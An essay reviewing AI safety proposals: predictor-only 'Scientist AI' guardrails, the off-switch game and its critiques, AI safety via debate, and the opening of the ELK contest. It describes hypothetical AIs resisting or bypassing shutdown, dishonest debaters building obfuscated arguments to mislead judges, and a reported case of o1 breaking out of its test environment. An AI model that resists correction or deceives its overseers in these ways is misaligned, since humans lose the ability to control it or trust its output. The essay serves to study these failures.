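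Bengio and colleagues cite Bostrom and several academic papers on "oracles", an older name for question-answering AIs, but not Karnofsky, Gwern, Drexler or Yudkowsky's 2012 reply. Proposals often reappear in this field without reference to earlier versions, as in the ELK contest, where many entrants submitted variants of the same few ideas. But much of the criticism had also appeared in academic papers, and Bengio and colleagues respond to it in detail.

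An AI's advice can be dangerous when its predictions make themselves come true. If an AI announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, whereas if it announces that the bank is sound, the bank survives. Either forecast would be correct, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the AI gives. One proposal is to have the AI predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This removes the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts, though the forecast may be wrong once people read it. The method also fails if the imagined situation contradicts the AI's data, because the calculation would then involve dividing by zero and any answer would count as correct. The proposal therefore suggests having a second copy of the system check whether releasing an answer could do harm.

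Their response to the planning objection is that the AI would learn from a fixed set of data, receive no reward for anything that happens in the world, and remember nothing from one question to the next. They add that theories containing a hidden agenda would be at a disadvantage because they are longer. Each extra bit of description halves a theory's starting weight, so an agenda that took only ten bits to describe would make the theory start out 1,024 times less likely.

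This calculation applies to an ideal reasoner, and a real system would use a neural network that only approximates one. Bengio and colleagues reply that a network with limited computing power would make worse predictions if it used any of that power on a secret plan. That seems right for a plan to seize control, which would not help it predict anything. But if Yudkowsky was right about hard problems, a network that planned its own reasoning would give better answers, so training would encourage such planning. Bengio and colleagues themselves want the system to spend extra time on hard questions, searching for explanations and proofs. It is unclear whether a very capable search of this kind would stay limited to explanations, and they say more research is needed.

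"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" largely accepts the economic objection that competition between companies and between countries favours agents. It argues that only global coordination can solve this, though coordination might be easier if a safer kind of AI could provide many of the same benefits. In the meantime, a Scientist AI could work as a guardrail for other companies' agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the system would block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit. The guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent, so whoever builds it has to keep up with the companies building agents.

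Users could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, carrying out the answers and reporting the results back. A Scientist AI keeps Karnofsky's two steps separate, as he wanted, but anyone can recombine them. Bengio and colleagues warn about this and call for guardrails and laws against it. They also suggest that a Scientist AI deliberately turned into an agent, with guardrails, might be a good starting point for building safer agents.

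A follow-up from July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argues formally that such a system can predict what agents will do without choosing its answers to achieve a goal. This is the most direct response so far to the planning objection. The argument covers only dangers that arise inside the predictor, and the abstract notes that people could still use the predictor as part of an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) goes further and recommends combining an agent with a predictor. In its example, the agent proposes a software patch and the predictor forecasts the consequences, with independent checks and other controls around both.

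### What the spread of agents shows

As of 2026, companies widely sell their leading models as agents, and customers use them to write and run software or carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains that selling agents makes business sense because users want them. So the economic objection was correct. Karnofsky had expected the danger to come from reckless programmers chasing power, but most of the demand came from ordinary customers.

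Gwern's other prediction, that tools would be less intelligent, is harder to assess. Language models learned a lot from predicting fixed collections of text, and for the first few years people mostly used them as chatbots that answered questions. Companies later trained them more heavily to complete tasks and connected them to other software. The same model can often suggest a command or run it, depending on how the developer sets it up. Karnofsky was right that suggesting an action and taking it are separable steps, but this also made it easy to add the second step.

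None of this shows that an AI that only made predictions would be unsafe, since customers can prefer a faster product to a safer one. The supplement also describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests, and argues that AIs behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. That is a reason to worry about systems trained by completing tasks, but Bengio and colleagues want to avoid that kind of training. A direct test would need a predictor trained as they describe and as capable as the leading models. In 2025 they wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had tried the necessary methods at that scale.

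The popularity of agents matters more for how much good a safe predictor could do. If the predictor could only replace agents, it would offer little protection while most people kept using them. It could still be useful as a guardrail if companies were willing to wait for its assessment before letting their agents act.

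## The off-switch game: a result repeated without its assumptions

If companies are going to sell agents, people need to be able to switch them off. An agent may have a reason to prevent this even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

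*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed making an AI unsure about what people want, so that it would treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was about to make a mistake. The paper proved that this works in a simple game between a human and a robot. Unlike Musk's plan, it was peer reviewed, and it was published in 2017 at IJCAI, a large AI conference. The proof is sound and the paper states its assumptions, but people sometimes left those assumptions out when they described the result to a wider audience.

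Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author, discussed the paper's origins on a podcast with Filan (2021). Russell, a co-author, had found when talking to other AI researchers about the dangers of AI that many did not recognize an AI system's incentive to resist shutdown. The team wanted a model simple enough to explain to non-technical friends, and that simplicity also made it easy to repeat without the details.

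### The game and an example

The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. U can be positive or negative, and the robot has only probabilities for its possible values. The human knows U but cannot write down her preferences in full for the robot. The robot's only aim is to get the best result for her, and it has three options. It can act without asking, which includes disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the switch.

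Acting is worth E[U], the average value of U, so a robot that doesn't consult the human can expect at most max(E[U], 0).

Now suppose the robot defers and the human is perfectly rational. She allows the action if U is positive, which yields U, and presses the switch if U is negative, which yields 0. The result is therefore max(U, 0), and the expected value of deferring is E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its expected value is at least E[U] and at least 0. Deferring is therefore never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks both a good and a bad outcome are possible.

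For example, a household robot might be deciding whether to clear out a cupboard. It assigns probability 0.6 to the owner being pleased (U = +10) and 0.4 to the cupboard containing something she treasures (U = −10). Acting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring to her has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she stops the robot if the cupboard contains something she treasures.

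Real people make mistakes. If the owner chooses wrongly with probability e, she sometimes blocks a good action and sometimes allows a bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 − 10e. An error rate of 10% reduces the value of deferring to 5. At 40%, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting, and at higher error rates the robot does better by ignoring her.

The robot's confidence matters just as much. In this example, a robot that thinks the action is probably good will defer only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot believes itself to be. A robot that is 99% sure will overrule a person who errs 2% of the time. If the robot is wrongly certain that U is +10, it values acting at 10 and deferring at 10 × (1 − e). It then sees no gain in deferring even to a perfect human, and any chance of human error makes acting look better. If its owner tries to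 switch it off, it will conclude that she is making a mistake.

### What the paper already conceded

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues covered human error with a more realistic model, in which people choose wrongly more often when little is at stake. They assumed that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and found that

advantage of deferring = σ² × R − |μ| × C.

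Here R measures how strongly the human's decision depends on the action's real value, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is attractive when the robot is very unsure and the human chooses well, but not when the robot has a strong opinion and she often overrules it for no good reason. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is imperfect, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

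"The Off-Switch Game" uses a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car as its example of a bad decision-maker. Showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. Designers also cannot solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. The paper warns that while an overconfident robot "will be difficult to correct", an underconfident one "will be ineffective".

The conclusion lists further limits. The game has only one decision, and the human's choice at the switch is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its switch, learn her preferences from them, and then decide for itself. The paper also left for future work the effects of a mistaken model of the human's preferences, and critics soon developed both points.

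### A robot with the wrong beliefs

One critic, Carey (2017), worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Carey's paper, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if the programmers make a mistake. The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a general framework in which an AI helps a person while learning the person's goals.

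In Carey's example, an AI can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 in good conditions and −50 in bad conditions. Good and bad conditions are equally likely, and only the human knows which apply. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, which makes the AI value the risky option at +54 in bad conditions. The faulty AI then values the risky option at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it will choose that option whatever the human tells it about the conditions.

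The fault and the bad conditions coincide in 5% of cases. These cases lower the expected payoff by 2.5, while the other 95% can raise it by at most 1.9, so people would do better not to use the AI. A switch that the AI can choose whether to obey does not help, because the faulty AI estimates an expected payoff of 0 from shutting down and at least 2 from carrying on.

Carey then tried several repairs:

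- If engineers hard-wire the AI to obey the switch, the human can order the safe option and shut the AI down if it disobeys. This is worth 0.9 on average. But if the AI can find a route that avoids the situation where the switch works, it will take it.
- If they give the AI a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when it is working properly.
- If they compensate it for exactly what it would lose by shutting down, it has no strong reason to avoid the switch. But even a tiny benefit from avoiding it, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts, would be enough to tip the balance.

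None of this contradicts the theorem, which assumes that the AI's beliefs about the human's preferences are correct given its evidence. Carey objected that an off switch is for emergencies in which "all other assurances failed", so it should not depend on the programmers having made no serious mistakes. Carey recommended a small, separate shutdown module that engineers could check rigorously and that would work even if the rest of the system was faulty. Carey thought researchers could probably describe such a module within the CIRL framework. MIRI's *New paper* presented Carey's work as a response to the off-switch paper and repeated this recommendation.

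Hadfield-Menell had also been studying mistaken models. As he told Filan, he worked with Smitha Milli and others on a follow-up in which a robot receives many rounds of orders. If the robot's model included irrelevant considerations, it eventually learned to ignore them. If the model left out things the person cared about, the robot could become confidently wrong and disobey as early as the first round. They proposed a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model can predict them. It starts using its own judgement only if the predictions are good.

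Carey also had a counterexample to this. Suppose the robot cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It will predict the human's orders perfectly, pass the trial, and then carry out the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will never obey an order to shut down.

Adam Gleave replied in a comment on his and Freedman's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022) that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. He added that, as far as he knew, Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors had never believed they had solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions. He seems right about what they believed, but his general point is less reassuring, because people most need an off switch when someone has implemented something wrongly. Research on stronger guarantees has continued, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*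 (2025) starts from a "no-go" result about AIs that simply maximize expected reward.

### A robot that can keep learning

Yudkowsky's objection, the problem of fully updated deference, is about what happens once the robot has learned everything it can. Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) explains the objection and includes replies from both sides. CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

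In one of Alexander's examples, an AI thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips and a programmer lunges for the off switch, so it rules out blue. If it now guesses between the other two, it can expect half of the best possible result. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they really want and might achieve 70% of the best result. Shutting down is better than guessing, and the advantage grows when there are thousands of theories to choose from.

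Yudkowsky pointed out that the AI could also refuse to shut down, find out what people want, and then provide it, which would be worth 100%. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain. The off-switch game leaves this option out because it ends after one decision.

If the AI learns what people want, its refusal may do no harm. The danger is that it learns the wrong thing and then has no further reason to listen. Alexander imagines an AI that aims to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It asks people for the colour, hears that it is red, and kills them all. Gleave gives a milder example in the comments on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*. An AI is convinced that its owner loves vanilla ice cream, so when the owner begs for chocolate, it concludes that the owner is embarrassed by such plain tastes.

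Russell, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, replied that an AI could become certain of something so terrible only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero from the start. If it ended up slightly wrong and people got 99.9% of what was possible, they would still be far better off than on their own. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, even if it is not certain. He thinks any learning rule people now know how to write down would settle far from real human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to switch off, but that AI still wouldn't let anyone switch it off.

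Russell is right that an AI should not rule anything out in advance, but that may not be enough. To learn from behaviour, the AI also needs a theory of how behaviour reflects preferences, and a bad theory can lead it to the wrong conclusion even if it considered the right one, as the vanilla AI may have considered chocolate. How far wrong a real system would go is an empirical question that neither side had the evidence to settle, and Alexander did not feel qualified to judge between them.

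Filan had raised a version of the problem with Hadfield-Menell in 2021. Hadfield-Menell replied that people's preferences may change, so the robot may always have more to learn, and that a robot that had correctly removed all its uncertainty would not need an off switch. But he also thought it was probably a mistake to build systems that end up as perfectly rational maximizers, which suggests he did not expect uncertainty alone to keep them safe.

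Freedman and Gleave use a game of 100 rounds to show how the one-decision assumption matters. The robot can take an action worth −1 or one worth +1, but does not know which is which. In the first round it proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut down. In a one-round game it would obey. With 99 rounds left, it does better by staying on and asking about the other action. This is a fairly mild failure, because the robot disobeys the shutdown order but does not take the action the human rejected. Freedman and Gleave found a simple repair, which is to give the human a third answer meaning "wait". The human can then reject a proposal without ending the game, and the robot has no reason to ignore a real shutdown order.

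### When each side knows something different

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the perfectly rational human, the shared goal and the single decision. Even with those assumptions, the robot sometimes bypasses the human.

In their main example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting the user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

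| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. This gives an average payoff of 1 overall. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user's answers stay the same, but she can now infer from being asked that the code is modern. The average payoff rises to 7/4, the most they can achieve without talking to each other.

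Giving the user more information can make the assistant defer to her less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the best policy is for the assistant to always ask her. When she can see the whole number, the best policy is to ask less often. Letting the assistant send a few messages can also reduce how often it defers. The problem goes away if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, because she can then make every decision as well as it could. In the first example, they would run the code only in the two good cases, for an average payoff of 2.

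In these examples the assistant ignores the switch for the user's benefit, and she does better as a result. But she may not be able to tell whether an assistant bypassed her because it knows something useful or because its goals are wrong. The more an AI knows that people do not, the harder it will be for them to tell.

### How people retold it

Russell presented the idea in an April 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017), one copy of which lists more than 1.4 million views. The talk keeps the assumption that the robot is uncertain and makes it central. The assumption that the human is rational appears only in the robot's reasoning: "the human might switch me off, but only if I'm doing something wrong." Russell did not explain that the theorem depends on this being true. He told the audience that they would be "provably better off" with such a machine, though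 he also called it a very simple example and a first step.

Some of the caveats came up in the questions afterwards. The host, Chris Anderson, asked whether engineers could hard-wire a robot to comply whenever anyone tried to switch it off. Russell called this a terrible idea and began describing a self-driving car carrying a five-year-old, an example much like the toddler in the paper. The audience heard about human error as an argument against hard-wired obedience, and not as a limit on the theorem. Russell also said that the robot would "only become more certain as it becomes more correct". Carey challenged this assumption the same year, and "The Off-Switch Game" had already warned about overconfident robots.

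In an even shorter 2022 summary, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Russell says the AI will announce its plan and let the human decide, whatever the plan is, unless it is already certain what she will choose. This leaves out human error. If the cupboard robot's owner errs 45% of the time, the robot cannot be certain what she will choose, but it still does better by acting without her. Alexander himself writes that "under plausible assumptions, the AI will always let itself be turned off", which at least tells readers that there are assumptions, and Yudkowsky's objection follows immediately.

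A short summary of the result can include its main limits. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, says that shutdown attempts "will tend to" persuade a suitably uncertain AI that it should shut down. Within a few sentences, it also cites Carey's objection and warns that too much uncertainty makes an AI perform badly.

Even an expert who knows the assumptions well can leave them out, as Russell did when summarizing his own paper. These few examples cannot show how often people do this, although citations in other sciences distort claims too. Hadfield-Menell was more cautious than Russell when he spoke with Filan. He called assistance games, the family of models that includes the off-switch game, "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He said that building today's AI as a solution to an assistance game would not meaningfully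 reduce the risk of catastrophe on its own, because current methods cannot keep track of the right kinds of uncertainty.

Researchers have nevertheless kept testing the assumptions. Garber and colleagues, including Russell himself, write in their abstract that even AIs helping perfectly rational people "sometimes avoid shutdown".

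## AI safety via debate: a proposal revised by its own authors

People who cannot judge an AI's advice themselves could have a second AI look for mistakes in it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested training two AIs to argue about a question in front of a human judge and rewarding the one that convinces the judge. All three worked at OpenAI and released the paper as a preprint. Over the next eight years, Christiano helped show where the idea fails, and Irving helped repair it.

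### The game

The two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides who provided the most true and useful information, and that debater wins while the other loses. Both debaters can be copies of the same AI, which improves by playing against itself, as AlphaGo did. After training, people can ask the AI a question and use its answer without holding a debate.

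In one of the paper's examples, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge may never have thought about passports, but each debater has a reason to mention whatever the other left out.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best way to win. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could settle whether the claim holds in practice, and they discussed ten reasons to worry. For example, judges might believe whatever they wanted to believe, and training an AI to be as convincing as possible "sounds dangerous".

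### Why a weak judge might be enough

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory different problems require. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that can only do quick calculations, and worked out which questions it could settle:

1. On its own, the judge can answer only questions that it can work out quickly.
2. If an AI proposes a solution, the judge can also handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check, like a large sudoku.
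3. If a second AI can reply, the judge can tell whether a proposal survives the best possible objection.
4. Each further round adds another layer of objections and replies. If longer questions get more rounds, the judge can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time.

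Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are among the first 2²⁰ numbers (about a million), and how many of them are in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in two, and they continue. After 20 rounds only one number is left, so the judge only has to do some simple arithmetic and check whether that number is prime, instead of checking all million.

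But Bob has to know which half is wrong. The proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always count the primes himself. Real AIs have limited computing power, which is why Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy.

They also ran a small experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only four or six pixels of each image. Two programs saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose misleadingly but could not fake. The judge's accuracy was as follows:

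| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar can switch digits | Debate, liar must commit to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The results in the last column are impressive because the liar had nine wrong digits to try for each image and won if any of them fooled the judge. Making the liar commit to an answer was clearly important. But the experiment involved no human judges and no chains of reasoning. The honest program could also see everything relevant to the question, so the experiment did not test what happens when an honest debater knows something is wrong but cannot find the error.

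### Trials with human debaters

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) described trials in which people served as both debaters and judges. The debaters argued about physics problems, and one of them defended a wrong answer. Barnes and Christiano wanted attentive judges who knew less than the debaters, so they chose people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong.

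The dishonest debaters found several ways to cheat, so the team changed the rules. When they were evasive, the team required them to set out their claims in a fixed format. When they made ambiguous statements and decided later what they had meant, the team introduced cross-examination. An AI debater's opponent could question a copy of it saved when it made the statement, and the copy would not know how the debate had gone since. For human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the questions.

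The team could not fix one problem, which they called obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, all of which have to be true. One step is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob may have good reasons to be sure that the conclusion is wrong, but he can only guess which step the judge should check. He has a one in a thousand chance of exposing the error, so it would take about 700 such debates to have an even chance of exposing it once.

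Now suppose Alice is honest and all 1,000 steps are true. A dishonest Bob can say exactly what the honest Bob said, that there is a mistake somewhere but he doesn't know where. The judge checks a step and finds it is true, which also happens in 999 out of 1,000 debates about the false argument. Depending on whether they trust long arguments, judges will therefore accept some false ones or reject some sound ones.

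An AI could check all the steps if there were only 1,000. The problem is serious when an argument is too long to check in full, or when each step needs a long argument of its own.

Alice can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. To defend a false claim F, she picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false. She then claims that A is true and that A implies F. In formal logic, "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false. Exactly one of her two claims is therefore false, and Bob cannot tell which unless he knows whether A is true. Alice can split each claim again in the same way. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false.

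Barnes and Christiano wrote that, as far as they could tell, they could construct arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they had been studying. Honest arguments did not look very different, since they were also long and often needed the judge to be at least 99% sure of a small point, which was probably too much to ask. The post does not measure how often the trick works. A commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

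Barnes and Christiano wrote, "We don't have a fix." They concluded that people could trust an argument only if random checks would probably expose a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many errors to overturn it.

According to the post, Irving and others had raised the basic objection several years earlier, pointing out that the best strategy might require more computing power than the debaters have. The post linked to an earlier discussion, but a reader who followed the link found a private Google Doc. The objection became much easier to find after the trials, when the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest also published on LessWrong, made the post its highlight.

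### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presented the first major repair. It passed peer review and appeared at ICML in 2024. In its basic method, Alice writes out her entire argument, Bob points to a mistake, and the judge has to check only that part. In the 1,000-step example, Bob would go through every step until he found the false one. A commenter on "Debate update" had suggested something similar in 2020, and the reply was that it would work only for arguments short enough to write down.

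Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that with this method an honest debater can win with only a little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. They extended the result to questions on which people disagree. For example, Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because she predicts that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks a group of people, and Alice wins if the proportion who see the flaw is close enough to her prediction. This version requires that small changes in such proportions have little effect on the final answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used a computer to check a version of this proof.

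These results assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and that Alice can write out an argument in steps people could check. The second assumption excludes many of the questions people would most want help with. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an AI may reach an answer in a few steps that make sense to it, while the version people could follow is too long for it to produce. Similarly, an experienced doctor can recognize an illness at a glance but need hours to justify the diagnosis to someone with no medical training. The 2023 paper lists the obfuscated arguments problem as an open question for arguments that are too long to write out.

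### Estimating where the flaw might be

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) tried to make long arguments usable again. Alice still splits her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now only estimates how likely each one is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one simple enough for a human to judge. Alice earns points by correctly identifying errors in Bob's estimates.

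In the 1,000-step example, Bob can say that exactly one step is false and that it could equally well be any of them. He gives each step a 0.1% chance of being false. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she cannot improve on his estimates and earns almost nothing. Bob has defeated a false argument without finding the mistake. (The actual protocol splits each claim into only a few parts at a time, because Bob's work grows very quickly with the number of parts.)

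However, a dishonest Bob can give the same estimates for a sound argument. Alice knows that every step is true, but whichever one she picks, she can only show that he was off by 0.1%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore prove that an honest Alice wins only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors about its parts cannot change the conclusion much. For instance, if two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, critics could discredit a few and most of the rest would still support it. A mathematical proof is usually unstable, because one false step can ruin it.

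Alice must also know the right answer to every smaller question that might come up. In return, Bob needs computing power comparable to hers, and he can hold his own against a dishonest Alice even if her argument is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness and not for safety. The exception is when Alice makes an argument stable by combining many independent pieces of evidence. Ten studies that all used the same faulty data would amount to only one piece of evidence, and the protocol cannot check for this. The guarantee against dishonesty also applies only on average over many questions.

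Barnes responded in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary on the Alignment Forum. Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but called the paper's title "a bit misleading", because the protocol did not solve the examples from 2020. A judge could always have avoided obfuscated arguments by rejecting any argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was doing this without rejecting sound arguments, and the new protocol still rejects sound arguments that are unstable. Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. Barnes expected the title to change, but the corrected version of July 2026 still has it.

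That version also corrected an error in the main theorem of the original preprint. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error before becoming co-authors. The 2025 forum discussion had been unusually expert, but it focused on what the theorem meant and did not catch the error.

### A limit on this kind of debate

In October 2026 the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick one of her smaller claims at random to examine further.

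Suppose Alice has to show that most of 99 published papers are correct and support her claim, and she says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, the true number is at most 49, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which, because picking one of the 66 at random gives him about a one in four chance of catching an error. The rules forbid Alice from relying on a margin as narrow as 50 of the 99, because a single error would then be enough to overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of catching it could be as low as one in 50.

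If judging each paper requires a similar argument about other evidence, and this continues for three levels, Bob still has at least a one in 64 chance of reaching a false claim. Checking everything would mean examining about 970,000 items. Running the debate roughly 190 times would expose a false conclusion with 95% probability.

Unlike the 2025 result, this guarantee applies to every individual question, and each side's honest strategy works whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts. For the 1,000-step argument, Bob and the judge would need roughly 1,000 checks between them to be reliable, which is close to what Barnes and Christiano had concluded from their trials. A better protocol would need another way to learn about human judgement, and Li and colleagues doubt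 that anyone could read it like computer code. They ask whether a protocol could make more use of Bob's own problem-solving ability, but their result suggests that this alone would not be enough.

### What experiments have shown so far

None of these theorems shows that debate works with real AIs and real judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes three experiments from 2023 and 2024, which found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after questioning a single AI or human adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. That is encouraging, but Irving wrote in the forum discussion that experiments since the original paper had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes suggested asking whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, instead of whether it beats some alternative by a statistically significant margin. Barnes also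 thought that the honest debaters in 2020 might have done better with more independent lines of evidence, so the problem could be less common than it seemed.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train small language models with the 2025 protocol, using questions about long reading passages. The models learned almost nothing. In a sample debate, the smaller claims drifted away from the original one, and the estimates stayed near 50%. Guan and Hou call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, but that is hard to accept because their models had at most eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones. They also kept the debates short and did not test obfuscated arguments. Still, their results illustrate one of the worries from 2018, that models may never learn honesty in training even if it is the best strategy in theory.

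The judges may be a bigger problem. All the protocols rely on people's verdicts being right, at least on simple questions and on average. When a forum commenter asked what would happen if people had a systematic bias, Irving called this "a big issue". He added that many organisations plan to use such methods to supervise AIs that do safety research, and that people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme might work. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title. In that study, AIs wrote debate speeches in different styles while keeping the facts and conclusions fixed, a sensible way to separate the effects of style and content.

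### Why this proposal could change

The original claim was precise, which helped. Irving and colleagues specified the rules of a game and said who should win it, so a dishonest debater who won reliably would be a counterexample. Musk's claim that a superintelligence would find people interesting suggests no comparable test.

Barnes and Christiano then asked people to try to win debates with wrong answers. When a trick worked, they changed the rules and tried again. The most serious problem appeared only after they had fixed the easier ones. A reader thinking of objections might well have stopped at evasiveness or ambiguity. The organisers of the ELK contest later tested proposals by looking for counterexamples in the same way.

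The people who published the failure had good reasons to want debate to work. Christiano had helped invent it, and Irving commented on drafts of the 2020 post before working on the repairs. They understood the proposal well enough to see which objections were serious, and nobody could dismiss them as hostile outsiders. But insiders can still miss errors, and it took three newcomers to find the one in the 2025 theorem.

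All this was expensive. Barnes and Christiano paid contractors to take part in the debates, and their earlier *Writeup* (2020) thanks researchers at OpenAI and the research organisation Ought for their help. Brown-Cohen and Piliouras worked at Google DeepMind, and Irving moved from there to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that offered grants of up to £200,000 in 2025. Australia's government has since helped fund *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) as part of its support for alignment research. Even with this support, the first repair took three years. Someone who posts an idea on a forum in their spare time is unlikely to get similar support.

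We cannot tell from one case which of these conditions were essential. The off-switch game also included a precise claim, and much of the criticism that improved it came from outside the original team. But short summaries of the two proposals differed in how well they conveyed the proposals' limits. In 2025 the UK institute published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a plan for arguing that an AI trained with debate is safe. Its one-line summary lists "solution to obfuscated arguments" among the things the plan still needs.

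## The ELK contest: 197 proposals tested against counterexamples

Christiano came to think that the worst remaining problems with debate would arise even if it worked as intended. An AI that predicts the world far better than people do may rely on facts that no debater or assistant can explain to them in time. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could train such an AI to report what it knows, a problem they called ELK. A few weeks later, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the small research organisation that published their report, offered prizes for solutions.

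### The diamond in the vault

The report's example is an AI that guards a diamond by controlling a building full of locks, traps and sensors that is too complicated for a person to operate. The AI's predictor works out what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate samples of predicted footage, and the system learns to carry out the actions whose footage they would rate highest.

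But some sequences of actions might let a thief put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera and leave with the real one, and the footage would look perfect. The predictor must have taken the photograph into account to predict this footage correctly, and in that sense the AI "knows" about the theft. Christiano and colleagues rely on clear cases like this one rather than a formal definition of knowledge.

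The developers therefore add a reporter, a second part that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in hard ones. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

- The **direct translator** finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
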